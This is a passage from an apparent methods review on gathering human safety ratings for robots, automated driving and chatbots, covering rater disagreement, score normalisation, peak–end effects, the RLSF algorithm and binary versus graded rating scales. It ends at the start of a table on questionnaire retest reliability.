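The index is also a doubtful measure of how feelings changed. For casualties, it fell from 0.88 in the first trial of each driving mode to 0.83 in the second, and the researchers conclude that repeated exposure made casualties feel less safe. Yet the average ratings they report for the same trials rose from 3.58 to 4.11. The raw ratings are better evidence for the basic finding that people the robot carried felt less safe than people who watched. A developer who collects labels only from onlookers would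 miss this difference.

### A hundred raters for every conversation

The most detailed evidence on lasting differences between raters comes from text, not physical behaviour. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into a harmful reply. In one part, DICES-350, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as suspicious speed or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most annotation projects. A second part, DICES-990, has 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations, from 173 people in the United States and India.

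The size of the differences in DICES is weak evidence of how much people would differ over driving. Its raters judged chatbot replies, which carry no risk of collision, and many of the questions concerned bias, misinformation and political views, where a person's background plausibly matters more than it does in judging a near miss.

Raters in DICES-350 answered 16 questions about each conversation, and one "yes" was enough to count it as unsafe. By that rule, they labelled just over 60% safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.24 according to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025). The rule may have lowered agreement. A slightly careless rater who wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of questions would label about 28% of harmless conversations unsafe, and would therefore look strict.

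Some conversations divided raters along racial lines. In one, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, against 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, but across all the conversations they found no clear effect of race on its own. Race mattered more in combination with gender or with the severity of the conversation. East Asian women reported fewer problems than East Asian men, while White and South Asian women reported more than the men in their groups. Indigenous raters reacted most strongly to severity. Their estimated chance of answering "unsafe" rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for White raters. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so that estimate is uncertain.

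Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, asked whether members of a group agree more with one another than with everyone else. They divided agreement within the group by agreement with outsiders, then shuffled the demographic labels among the raters many times to see how often chance produced a ratio as extreme. Neither age nor gender alone gave a significant result in DICES-350. The ratio was 1.26 for White men, who chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, and 0.54 for Asian women, who agreed more with outsiders than with each other. Only the ratio for White men remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, and it is based on just nine people.

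Demographic background explains little of the difference between raters. When Homan and colleagues added race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection to their model, the standard deviation between raters only fell from about 0.85 to 0.81. The comparison is rough, because 44 people had not reported their race. The small drop fits earlier research reviewed in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), in which people's moral values and individual rating habits predicted their safety labels better than demographic groups did. Values and habits are harder to record, so researchers keep using demographics as a substitute. A panel with the right mix of ages and races may therefore still have an unrepresentative mix of standards.

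Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate sincere differences from rater error and poor task design. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues made some progress in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) by fitting a short set of readable rules to each DICES rater's labels and comparing it with rules fitted to the expert labels. Some raters had marked conversations unsafe whenever the *user* was offensive, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. They had misread the instructions, but because they repeated the mistake, it would have looked like a stable standard in a repeated-items test. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about something harmful. The instructions didn't settle those cases, so the disagreement was about what safety requires.

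The first group needs clearer instructions, while the second shows a developer where the policy is incomplete. It is less certain how far the fitted rules capture a person's reasoning, because the researchers tested the method mainly on language models acting as raters. The rules reproduced 71% to 83% of each model's labels.

Later datasets extend the design. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people from 30 demographic groups gave 31,980 responses to 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts, and agreement was again 0.24. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) expands the DICES prompts but uses language models as raters, so it adds no evidence about how people differ.

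### Adjusting for strict and lenient raters

If raters differ mainly in strictness, a developer can rescale their scores before combining them. *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (Deo and Trivedi, 2018) did this with ratings of people behind the wheel of a Tesla that was steering itself on Californian freeways. Five raters judged how ready the driver was to take back control, not how well the car drove. They watched 30-second clips and gave a score from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for every two seconds. All five rated the same 20 clips, and two of them rated each of another 240.

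The adjustment, called percentile normalisation, has four steps:

1. Collect all of one rater's scores on the 20 shared clips and sort them. At 15 scores per clip, that makes 300.
2. Do the same for all five raters together, which makes 1,500.
3. When a rater gives a score, find the percentile range it occupies in her own list.
4. Replace it with the average of the scores in that range of the combined list.

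The same lists then convert scores on the other 240 clips. They are built from shared clips because otherwise a rater who happened to receive the worst drivers would look strict, and the method would wrongly raise her scores.

Rater 1 rarely gave more than 3, and rater 4 mostly gave 3 to 5. On the shared clips, normalisation raised the ICC for absolute agreement from 0.415 to 0.582, while the ICC for consistency stayed at 0.58. These figures imply that differences in strictness between raters had made up about 29% of the variance in scores, and that normalisation removed almost all of them. Normalisation is worth trying when the two ICCs are far apart, but it would have improved agreement little in the Norwegian grant reviews, where strictness was a minor source of disagreement.

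To see how differing standards cause problems, suppose a strict and a lenient rater each score a car's safety in five clips, on a scale where 5 is safest and anything below 3 counts as unsafe.

| Clip | Strict rater | Lenient rater | Either rater, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |

The strict rater's 1s fill the bottom 40% of her list. The bottom 40% of the combined list is 1, 1, 2, 2, which averages 1.5, so each of her 1s becomes 1.5. The lenient rater's 3s become 1.5 in the same way. The raters put the clips in the same order, and after normalisation they agree perfectly.

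Before normalisation, the strict rater called four clips unsafe and the lenient one called none unsafe. Afterwards, both call two unsafe. Suppose the strict rater was right, because in clips 3 and 4 the car followed a lorry too closely to stop in time. Normalisation has then turned two correct warnings into "safe" labels and left no record that anyone objected to those clips. If the lenient rater was right, it has created two false alarms. The method moves every rater's standard to the middle of the panel, whether or not the middle is correct. This does no harm when a developer only needs to rank clips, but it can when the scores have to meet a fixed threshold.

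Deo and Trivedi trained their software with the average normalised score as the ground truth. They had no measured take-overs to show whether rater 1 was too strict or the other four were too generous. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, separately measures two possible sources of higher agreement: useful coordination over when an event begins, and the loss of real differences over what the event was. Developers who normalise scores should at least keep the originals and check a strict rater's extra warnings against measurements such as following distance.

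### Whose standard to use

Majority voting works well when raters share a standard and disagree only because of mistakes. If each of five raters is independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. A vote also produces a single rule for behaviour that affects many people, such as how closely cars may pass cyclists.

When standards differ, the result can depend on who is on the panel. Among DICES raters who weren't unsure, 64% called the lynching-tree reply unsafe. Random panels of three drawn from them would label it *safe* by majority vote about 30% of the time. Majorities can also be more lenient than specialists. In DICES-350, the expert label and the crowd's majority differed on 34% of conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". The experts came from the team that writes the rating guidelines, so they may have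 known the rules better without being better judges of harm.

A developer can instead keep the whole distribution and train on the share of raters who said "unsafe". This distinguishes clips that divide people 51 to 49 from clips that nearly everyone condemns, and lets whoever is accountable for the system decide later how much disagreement to accept. *SimBench* (2025) similarly uses the distribution of ratings in DICES-990 to test whether language models can reproduce the spread of human answers. But a distribution takes many raters to measure. If 60% of people would call a clip unsafe, the share in a panel of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points. The share also doesn't measure severity, because a scraped bumper and a probable death could both get 60%. Somebody still has to choose a cut-off, because the car must either brake or not.

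Others would protect the most cautious group, because a missed hazard can injure someone while a false alarm usually only wastes time. This argument is strongest when the cautious people are also the ones at risk, like the casualties on the evacuation robot. To protect the cautious group, Oesterling and colleagues suggest fitting rules to each group's labels, then adding the rules found only in under-represented groups to the majority's rules. Each rule can only make a verdict more cautious, so the combined set still catches everything the majority's rules caught.

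False alarms accumulate in the same way. If ten groups each wrongly flag a different, random 5% of safe behaviour, the combined rules flag 40% of it. A misread instruction can also become a binding rule. Excess caution can itself be dangerous on the road, because a car that brakes unnecessarily can be hit from behind.

The remaining option is to fit a threshold to each user. This makes most sense for behaviour that affects one person, such as how near a household robot comes to its owner, because nobody else's standard should take priority. Pandey and colleagues fitted a ρ for every participant and found that people fell into a handful of types, which could let a robot start with a reasonable guess about a new user. But some types contained only two or three people. The robot used the same ρ for everyone during the trials, so the study can't show that personal settings would make anyone feel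 safer. A single number per user can represent how strict someone is in general, but not a specific fear, such as a fear of lorries.

Personal thresholds are hard to defend when other people share the danger. A passenger who enjoys speed shouldn't be able to decide how much risk a cyclist faces. One solution is to set a common cost threshold d and let each user choose a personal threshold no higher than d, so that passengers can make the car more cautious but not less.

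## What one label for a whole episode leaves out

A rater with a settled standard who pays full attention can still give a label that misleads an algorithm, because one label has to cover many moments. "Unsafe" may refer to the half second in which a car nearly clipped a cyclist, or to a whole minute of tailgating. A learned cost function must give a value to every moment, so the algorithm has to guess which moments led to the label. This is called credit assignment, and wrong guesses do the same damage as labelling errors.

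### A score for the worst moment

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, studied this loss of detail with 2,164 people. They made videos of 105 scripted events on a simulated motorway, seen from an automated car. In these events, the car ahead braked hard, another car merged in front and then braked, another car changed lanes towards the automated car, or the automated car joined dense traffic. Each event lasted 30 or 36 seconds and was split into six-second clips. After each clip, participants rated how risky its most dangerous moment had felt on a slider from 0 to 10. The researchers kept 141,628 ratings.

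Such a score gives the height of the highest point in a clip, but not when it came or how long the danger lasted. To recover the whole curve of perceived risk, r(t), the researchers assumed that it consists of a baseline plus a response to each scripted manoeuvre:

r(t) = baseline(t) + combined responses wᵢ · kᵢ(t − τᵢ)

score for a clip ≈ highest value of r(t) during that clip

Here τᵢ is the scripted time at which a car brakes or changes lanes, kᵢ is a curve that rises quickly and falls slowly, and wᵢ is the height of the response. For each participant and event, software adjusts the heights and the baseline until the peak in every clip is close to the participant's score.

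The shape of the curves came from an earlier driving-simulator experiment, reported in *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation* (He, Stapel and colleagues, 2022). The 25 participants supervised an automated car and pressed a sensor on the steering wheel harder whenever they felt less safe, which gave a continuous record of perceived risk.

The researchers tested the method on nine events from the same experiment that they had not used to set the shapes. They cut each 18-second record into three pieces and kept only the highest value in each piece and the values at the start and end. The method rebuilt the curves from these five numbers with an average error of 0.29 points on the ten-point scale and an average rank correlation of 0.72. However, the error can be small just because little happens. In one mild event it was 0.27, but the rebuilt curve did not correlate significantly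 with the recorded one.

The check also covers only one of the four types of event, and in it the method received exact maxima computed from sensor readings. Online participants had to remember the worst moment and turn it into a number, and the check doesn't test how well they did that.

The rebuilt curves show that clips with similar worst-moment scores can differ widely in average risk. In one clip, the automated car follows another closely for all six seconds. In a second, the car ahead brakes suddenly and the danger passes. Peak risk is similar, at 5.41 for the close following and 5.11 for the braking, but average risk is 5.41 for the close following and 2.78 for the braking. If cost adds up over time, as it does in safe reinforcement learning, the close following should have almost twice the total cost.

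The pattern also differs between types of event. Among clips with scores around 4, the median of average risk was 3.30 when a car changed lanes towards the automated one and 1.97 when a car merged and braked. Part of this gap comes from the method, which builds a rise and fall in risk into the curve after each braking manoeuvre. He and colleagues warn against using the curves to time peaks within a clip. But tailgating lasts longer than a single sharp braking, and a score for the worst moment can't reflect that difference in duration, even if the rater chooses it carefully.

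### Peaks, endings and duration

People may report the worst moment even when nobody asks for it. After each event in the simulator experiment, He and colleagues asked, "How dangerous do you think was the previous event?" The answers agreed closely with the continuous record, especially with the hardest press on the sensor, according to the evidence review in van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*. Participants may still have been judging the whole event, because the events were short and those with a higher peak probably had a higher average too.

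In a 1993 experiment by Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman, described in *From Experience to Memory*, people watched short plotless films and continuously moved a slider to show how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, then rated each film as a whole. The most intense moment and the final moments together predicted that rating best, a pattern now known as the peak–end rule. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* reports that people gave similar overall ratings in sessions without the slider, so it does not seem to have caused the pattern by drawing attention to the peaks.

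*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes another early experiment, which separated the ending from total discomfort. Participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. On another occasion they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. Most participants chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

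*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from this literature. Peaks and endings correlated at 0.58 with people's overall evaluations, and the average of all moments correlated about as strongly. The length of the experience had essentially no effect, which psychologists call duration neglect. *Mental effort and discomfort* similarly found that average, peak and final discomfort during a demanding mental task each helped to explain people's later ratings, but total discomfort did not.

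Duration neglect is a problem for an algorithm that treats a rating as a sum of costs. Suppose a rater gives an overall danger score of 6 to a clip with five seconds of tailgating, and another 6 to a clip with ten seconds of it. To match both scores, the algorithm has to assign tailgating a cost of 1.2 per second in the shorter clip and 0.6 in the longer one, although the car behaved the same way in both. A single cost per second cannot match both scores, and the resulting error will look like inconsistency in the rater.

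The peak–end rule is less reliable for calmer experiences. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* notes that the classic demonstrations used ice water, endoscopies and labour pain. When people judged ordinary days, the average of their feelings, weighted by duration, best predicted their judgements, and they largely ignored how the day ended. *Understanding the relationship between retrospective soundscape attributes and continuous pleasantness and eventfulness* (Hou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also found no special role for the ending in 30-second recordings of city streets. The 33 participants rated each street's sound continuously and again afterwards. The average over all 30 seconds matched the later ratings better than the average of the first, middle or last ten seconds.

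Most driving is uneventful, more like a city street than an endoscopy. Raters may therefore judge uneventful clips by their average moment and frightening ones by their most intense moment. If so, no single formula would convert their overall scores into costs. The wording of the question also matters. In research on well-being, Back (2025) found that peak and end effects depended on whether people answered a global question or a more specific one.

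Where a clip stops could also affect its rating. Van Elburg and colleagues had 32 people turn a knob to show their comfort during a simulated automated drive. Comfort fell in corners and under braking, then recovered as the ride went on, sometimes to above neutral. If endings affect ratings of driving, a clip that includes the recovery will seem safer than one that stops at the braking.

Continuous ratings would show both the recovery and how long the danger lasted, but they require constant attention and may be noisier. The review by van Elburg and colleagues cites a simulator study of comfort in which separate ratings on a smartphone were more repeatable and less biased than continuous pressing.

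### A filter that removes disagreement about timing

Each participant in the motorway study rated 16 events, four of each type. Three types had five clips per event and the fourth had six, so everyone who finished gave 3 × 4 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 84 ratings. For 2,164 people, that makes 181,776. The study includes 141,628 of these, so the researchers discarded 40,148, or 22%.

A filter for inattention is the remaining step that could explain this loss, because the researchers had already removed all 177 people who gave up or rushed before they arrived at 2,164. For every event, they correlated each participant's five or six scores with the average scores of all participants, and dropped that person's scores for the event if the correlation was below 0.3. The number of ratings left for each type of event fits this explanation, since it always divides exactly into complete sets of five or six. Losses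 ranged from 16% for cars that merged and braked to 25% for cars that changed lanes.

A correlation depends on whether scores rise and fall together, not on how high they are. The filter therefore keeps people who disagree about how dangerous an event was and removes people who disagree about when it was dangerous. Take an event in which the average scores for five clips are 2, 3, 7, 4 and 2:

| Rater | Scores for the five clips | Correlation with the average | Result |
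|---|---|---|---|
| Much stricter than average | 5, 6, 10, 7, 5 | 1.00 | Kept |
| Alarmed one clip earlier | 3, 7, 4, 2, 2 | 0.13 | Removed |

The second rater may have noticed the merging car six seconds before most people did. A developer who wants a car to anticipate danger would have good reason to keep her scores. Another rater might give all five clips the same score, perhaps because the car follows too closely throughout. The correlation is then undefined, and the published rule doesn't cover this case.

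The filter also often misses the carelessness it is meant to catch. With five scores, random answers have a correlation above 0.3, and so pass the filter, about 31% of the time. If all the removed scores were random, then nearly a third of the original scores were random, and about one in eight of the remaining scores still are. If the true share of random scores was much lower, the filter must have removed a good deal of sincere disagreement.

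Such a filter produces part of any agreement calculated after it. Sets of five random scores that passed it would have an average correlation of about 0.59 with the group's average. The filter will also have sharpened the peaks in the group's curves by removing people whose peaks came early or late. Researchers who want to report agreement should calculate it before filtering, or detect inattention in a way that doesn't depend on agreeing with others, such as asking what colour the merging car was.

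### Learning from a label that means "at least one unsafe moment"

Chirra and colleagues count a whole segment as unsafe if it contains one unsafe state, which avoids the uncertainty about how people summarise a clip. They expect this rule to produce more consistent labels than free judgment would, and they built their algorithm, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), around it.

Training alternates between collecting labels and improving the policy. The current policy produces a batch of episodes, and an evaluator watches some of them and labels each segment. The algorithm then fits a cost function that gives each state-action pair a cost of 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe), and uses it to train the policy further. To reduce the number of labels needed, RLSF shows the evaluator only episodes with enough states unlike those already labelled.

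Let pₜ be the algorithm's estimate of the probability that the state and action at step t are safe. A segment of k steps is safe only if every step is safe, so

P(segment is safe) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

The usual way to fit such a model is to choose the estimates that make the observed labels most probable. This means minimising the sum of −log P over the segments labelled safe and −log(1 − P) over those labelled unsafe.

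In a long segment, the product P falls towards zero. Even if each of 500 steps is given a 99% probability of being safe, P is only 0.7%. At 50% per step, roughly where an untrained model begins, P is about 10⁻¹⁵¹. The model's prediction is then already almost 100% unsafe, so an "unsafe" label adds almost no information and doesn't help identify the step responsible. When Chirra and colleagues tried to train on this loss directly, the gradients, which determine how much each training update changes the model, either vanished or exploded.

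Their solution is a surrogate loss, which replaces 1 − P for unsafe segments with

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

This is the probability that *every* step was unsafe. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the algorithm can train on each step separately. In practice, each step gets the label of its segment. That label is wrong for most steps in most unsafe segments, but the only errors are safe steps labelled "unsafe". Safe steps are also labelled "safe" in other segments, so with enough data they should become distinguishable from unsafe steps, which are always labelled "unsafe".

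The paper proves that the surrogate is never smaller than the original loss, because "every step was unsafe" can't be more probable than "at least one was". Keeping the surrogate low therefore keeps the original loss low. But an answer that minimises the original loss may not minimise the surrogate. If only one step in a segment is unsafe and the algorithm labels every step correctly, the original loss is zero but the surrogate is infinite, because the surrogate penalises any confidence that a step in an unsafe segment was safe.

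The estimate that minimises the surrogate has a simple form:

p\*(s, a) = d_g / (d_g + d_b)

Here d_g is how often the state and action occur in segments labelled safe, and d_b is how often they occur in segments labelled unsafe. RLSF assigns a cost of 1 when p\* is below one half, that is, when d_b is larger than d_g. Some invented counts from highway driving show what this does:

| What the car is doing | In safe segments (d_g) | In unsafe segments (d_b) | p\* | Learned cost | True cost |
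|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping its lane | 900 | 300 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Signalling to pull out | 20 | 60 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Cutting in too closely | 0 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Signalling is harmless, but this car usually signals just before it cuts in, so the algorithm learns to treat the signal as dangerous. The rater made no mistake, and more labels of the same kind would not help. The error disappears if the car also signals before overtaking safely, or if the segments are short enough to separate the signal from the cutting in.

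RLSF can therefore overestimate a policy's cost but not underestimate it. The paper shows that the learned cost exceeds the true cost by the (discounted) number of times the policy enters safe states that the algorithm has wrongly marked unsafe. So if a policy's learned cost is within the safety threshold, its true cost is too.

The guarantee applies to an ideal version of the algorithm, in which every state appears in the labelled data, the fitted model reaches the exact minimum of the surrogate, and the evaluator never misses an unsafe state.

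Too much caution also lowers reward, because the policy avoids harmless states. The policy keeps visiting states that the algorithm wrongly considers safe, and so gets new labels for them, but it may stop producing the episodes that would correct the opposite error. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this loop contributed to the excessive caution they saw when the algorithm kept only its most recent labels. Raising the threshold to offset the bias improved results in one task, but the guarantee fails if the increase is larger than the bias, and the size of the bias isn't known in advance.

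### How long a segment can be

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on eleven standard simulated tasks and three driving scenarios, using scripted labels throughout. Their benchmark was a conventional algorithm that was given the true costs. They compared its best run with the average of RLSF's runs, which favours the benchmark.

The paper reports that RLSF reached at least about 80% of the benchmark's performance in seven of the eleven tasks. It earned 94% of the benchmark's reward with a simulated two-legged walker, but only about half in two tasks that required pushing a block past obstacles. In the swimming, running, hopping and walking tasks, it broke the safety limit in fewer than 0.3% of steps. Another method, which learned from labels for every episode, broke the limit in 59% of steps in the running task. In the driving scenarios, RLSF was about as safe as the benchmark.

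The learned costs could also transfer to a different robot. When the researchers trained a four-legged robot with costs learned from a much simpler one, it earned somewhat less reward than with the true costs but also incurred less cost on average. A cost function that errs on the side of caution would be expected to have this effect, although each comparison rests on only three runs.

These results depend heavily on segment length. In seven of the fourteen environments, one label covered an entire episode of 500 or 1,000 steps. All seven had simple limits on the robot's position or speed. In the other seven, which included all the driving scenarios, each segment was a single step. The tasks with obstacles needed such short segments because contact with an obstacle was brief and too hard to locate from a label for the whole episode. In the driving scenarios, an untrained policy was so dangerous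 that any long segment would have been labelled unsafe, and there would have been nothing to learn from identical labels.

Single-step labels are easy for a script to produce, but not for a person:

| Task | Episodes shown | Steps per episode | Steps per label | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling without crossing a boundary | 890 | 500 | 500 | 890 |
| Overtaking on a two-lane road | 2,912 | 100 | 1 | about 291,000 |
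| Reaching a goal past obstacles | 7,892 | 1,000 | 1 | about 7.9 million |

At one label per second, a person would need about 81 hours to label the overtaking task alone. RLSF shows that labels for whole episodes can be enough in some tasks, but they were not enough in driving, the paper's example of a task whose cost is hard to write down.

RLSF classifies a safe step correctly if at least half of the segments containing it have no unsafe steps. If a fraction q of steps is unsafe, independently of one another, then for segments of k steps this requires (1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹ to be at least ½. When one step in a thousand is unsafe, segments can be up to 693 steps long. At 2% the limit is 35 steps, and at 20% it is four. Real hazards cluster together, which leaves more segments entirely safe and allows longer ones, but harmless steps that usually come just before a hazard need shorter segments. A developer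 could start with short segments while the policy is still often unsafe and lengthen them as it improves.

Mathematical work on segment length supports the case for short segments when labels are binary. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divide an episode of H steps into m equal segments. In their model, the probability of a thumbs-up is a logistic function of the total reward in the segment. They prove that the reward lost during learning grows with a factor of about

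exp( H · r_max / 2m )

where r_max is the largest possible reward for one step. With H = 100 and r_max = 0.1, the factor is about 148 for one label per episode and 2.7 for five. When a segment's total is very high or very low, the answer is almost always the same, so it reveals little about any single action. Shorter segments have smaller totals, and the answers vary more.

If raters instead report the segment's total reward with some random error, the number of segments hardly matters. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend both results to problems with very many states. They also find that dividing an episode according to what happened in it brings little benefit over dividing it into equal lengths, at least in the bounds they can prove.

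Neither paper uses human raters, and the result for totals assumes a rater who adds up every moment, which duration neglect suggests people don't do. Developers should therefore be wary of relying on the theory to justify collecting one numerical score for a long episode.

### Which question to ask the rater

The studies in this section use three different instructions. RLSF requires an unsafe label if any moment is unsafe, the motorway study asked for a score for the worst moment, and most of the psychological research asked for an overall impression. The table applies these instructions to three imaginary six-second clips, with the danger in each second scored from 0 to 10 and scores of 7 or more counted as unsafe. The evidence on how people form overall impressions is mixed, so the table calculates them in two ways, by averaging the peak and the final second and by averaging all six seconds.

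| Clip | Danger in each second | Any unsafe moment | Worst moment | Overall: peak and end | Overall: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss halfway through | 1, 1, 8, 2, 1, 1 | Unsafe | 8 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Near miss at the end | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 8 | Unsafe | 8 | 8 | 2.3 |
| Tailgating throughout | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | Safe | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Labelling an episode unsafe if any moment in it is unsafe suits hazards that must never happen, such as hitting a pedestrian, because one occurrence breaks the rule and its duration hardly matters. It works badly for danger that accumulates. Tailgating has the highest total in the table, 36 against 14 for each near miss, but it is the only clip labelled safe. Lowering the cut-off to 6 would label it unsafe, but then a single second at 6 would get the same label as six seconds.

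A score for the worst moment contains more information than an "any unsafe moment" label. A developer can turn the score into that label by choosing a cut-off, and can change the cut-off later without asking anyone to watch the clips again, but cannot recover the score from the label. The score's advantage shrinks if raters differ in strictness.

An overall impression is probably the most useful of the three for learning whether passengers will enjoy a ride, but it is the hardest to turn into a cost for each moment. If raters follow the peak–end rule, the near miss halfway through scores below the tailgating and the near miss at the end scores above it, even though the two near misses are equally severe. A developer who cuts videos at fixed intervals would create these scoring differences by accident.

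None of the three instructions measures how long the danger lasted. Raters could score the worst moment and then separately estimate how many seconds the car was in danger. They would give the tailgating clip a score of 6 and a duration of six seconds, and either near miss a score of 8 and a duration of one second. Duration neglect need not prevent this. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* points out that people leave duration out of their overall evaluation but do not entirely lose the information. Researchers would still have to test how accurately people can estimate the length of a danger that lasts only a second or two.

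## Binary labels, graded scales and comparisons

Once a developer has decided what raters should judge, such as the worst moment in a clip, the raters can label the clip safe or unsafe, give it a number, or pick the safer of two clips. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning often prefer safe/unsafe labels, partly because they think people give them more consistently than numbers. This claim is plausible and is one reason for the design of RLSF, but the papers that Chirra and colleagues cite for it contain no measurement of it.

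### Where the claim comes from

Chirra and colleagues say that people find safe/unsafe labels more intuitive than numbers, and that research has shown numerical feedback to be less consistent. Their source for the second claim is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a paper on training simulated robots and programs that play video games from people's choices between pairs of short clips.

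Christiano and colleagues write that people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when giving each one an absolute score, particularly with simulated robots. Safe/unsafe labels differ from comparisons because the person labelling a clip has to decide where good ends and bad begins, which isn't necessary when picking the better of two clips. The remark also describes the researchers' experience, not an experiment, and they give no figure for how often anyone repeated a score or a comparison.

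Christiano and colleagues tested comparisons against scores, using a program to supply both. The program either picked whichever clip had earned more reward or reported each clip's exact total, which the algorithm learned to predict. Comparisons worked much better for the simulated robots, while neither method was consistently better in the video games. The program never made a mistake, so inconsistency can't explain the difference. The researchers think the likely reason is that the robots' rewards varied widely in size, which made the exact totals hard to predict.

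Chirra and colleagues also cite the paper to support their "any unsafe moment" rule. But Christiano and colleagues asked people only for comparisons, so their experiments did not test that rule or any alternative to it.

The RLSF paper supports its claim about ease of use by citing *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024). Wachi and colleagues start from the premise that safety feedback can often take only two values, particularly when it comes from humans. This premise concerns what feedback is available, not which kind people find easier to give. They tested their algorithm on 20-by-20 grids, where randomly generated safety functions, rather than people, supplied every label.

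Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, also argued for having people label actions safe or unsafe, because this is "more natural for humans to provide". Their example is a cleaning robot that has to learn from its owner's labels not to roll down the stairs or vacuum up the owner's possessions. They state that a good algorithm should use binary labels but cite no evidence that people find them more natural, and their own algorithm assumes the labeller is always right.

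The claim therefore rests on two assertions and one remark about a different kind of question. It could still be true, but testing it requires defining "consistent" carefully.

### More categories, more boundaries

The simplest measure of consistency is how often a rater gives exactly the same answer twice, but it favours scales with few categories. A person who answers at random will repeat herself half the time with two categories and a tenth of the time with ten.

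An attentive rater will also change her answer more often on a scale with more categories, because it has more boundaries to cross. Suppose the danger in a set of clips is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and each clip seems half a point more or less dangerous to her on a second viewing. The table shows how often her answers change if she sorts the clips into equal categories.

| Number of categories | Clips that change category | Width of a category | Average distance between a clip's danger and the middle of its category |
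|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 5 points | 1.25 points |
| 5 | 20% | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 45% | 1 point | 0.25 points |

Her judgment is equally unsteady in all three rows, but she changes nine times as many answers with ten categories as with two. However, a change on the ten-category scale moves a clip by only one point, while a change between two categories turns "safe" into "unsafe". The answers she doesn't change also contain less information with two categories, because a clip with a danger of 0.5 and one with a danger of 4.5 are both "safe".

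The 5% figure depends on the clips being spread evenly across the danger scale. If they all lay between 4 and 6, a quarter of the safe/unsafe labels would change on the second viewing. Training may well produce such clips, because a policy can often get more reward by driving closer to the limit of what is acceptable. Raters could then appear less consistent as the policy improves, even if they are just as careful.

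Questionnaire designers have long known about this trade-off. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* describes a review by Cox, which argued that a finer scale can convey more information if people are able to use the extra steps, but otherwise adds error. Cox concluded that two or three options are too few and that more than nine bring no benefit, though no single number suits every purpose. According to *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, having too many categories can also make the meaning of each one less clear.

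Bennett and colleagues favour binary labels, but they illustrate a drawback of having only two categories. They imagine a safety function that follows a straight line as the situation changes. Even if binary labels are error-free, an algorithm learns nothing from them about the situations between the last one labelled safe and the first one labelled unsafe. It can work out where the line crosses the safety limit if the labels are numerical, even if they contain some error.

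If a rater watching a car follow a lorry labels a gap of 30 metres safe and a gap of 10 metres unsafe, the limit could be anywhere in between. If she instead scores the danger as 2 at 30 metres and 8 at 10 metres, and anything above 5 counts as unsafe, a straight line between the two scores puts the limit at 20 metres. Even if each score is off by up to half a point, the limit must be between about 18 and 22 metres. This calculation assumes that danger rises in a straight line as the gap shrinks, and that somebody has chosen 5 as the cut-off. A safe/unsafe label needs no separate cut-off because the rater applies her own standard when she chooses the label.

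### When people answer the same question twice

The most useful evidence on whether short scales make real people more consistent comes from research on questionnaires. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000), 149 people, most of them students, rated the service at a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person answered the same five questions, about qualities such as promptness and cleanliness, on 11 different scales in random order. Ten of the scales had from 2 to 11 categories, and on the other people wrote a number from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the whole questionnaire.

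People also rated each scale from 0 to 100 for how easy and quick it was to use, and for how well it let them express their feelings. The table gives the results for most of the scales. Retest reliability is the correlation between the first and second sets of ratings.

| Categories | Retest reliability | Easy to use | Quick to use | Lets me express my feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
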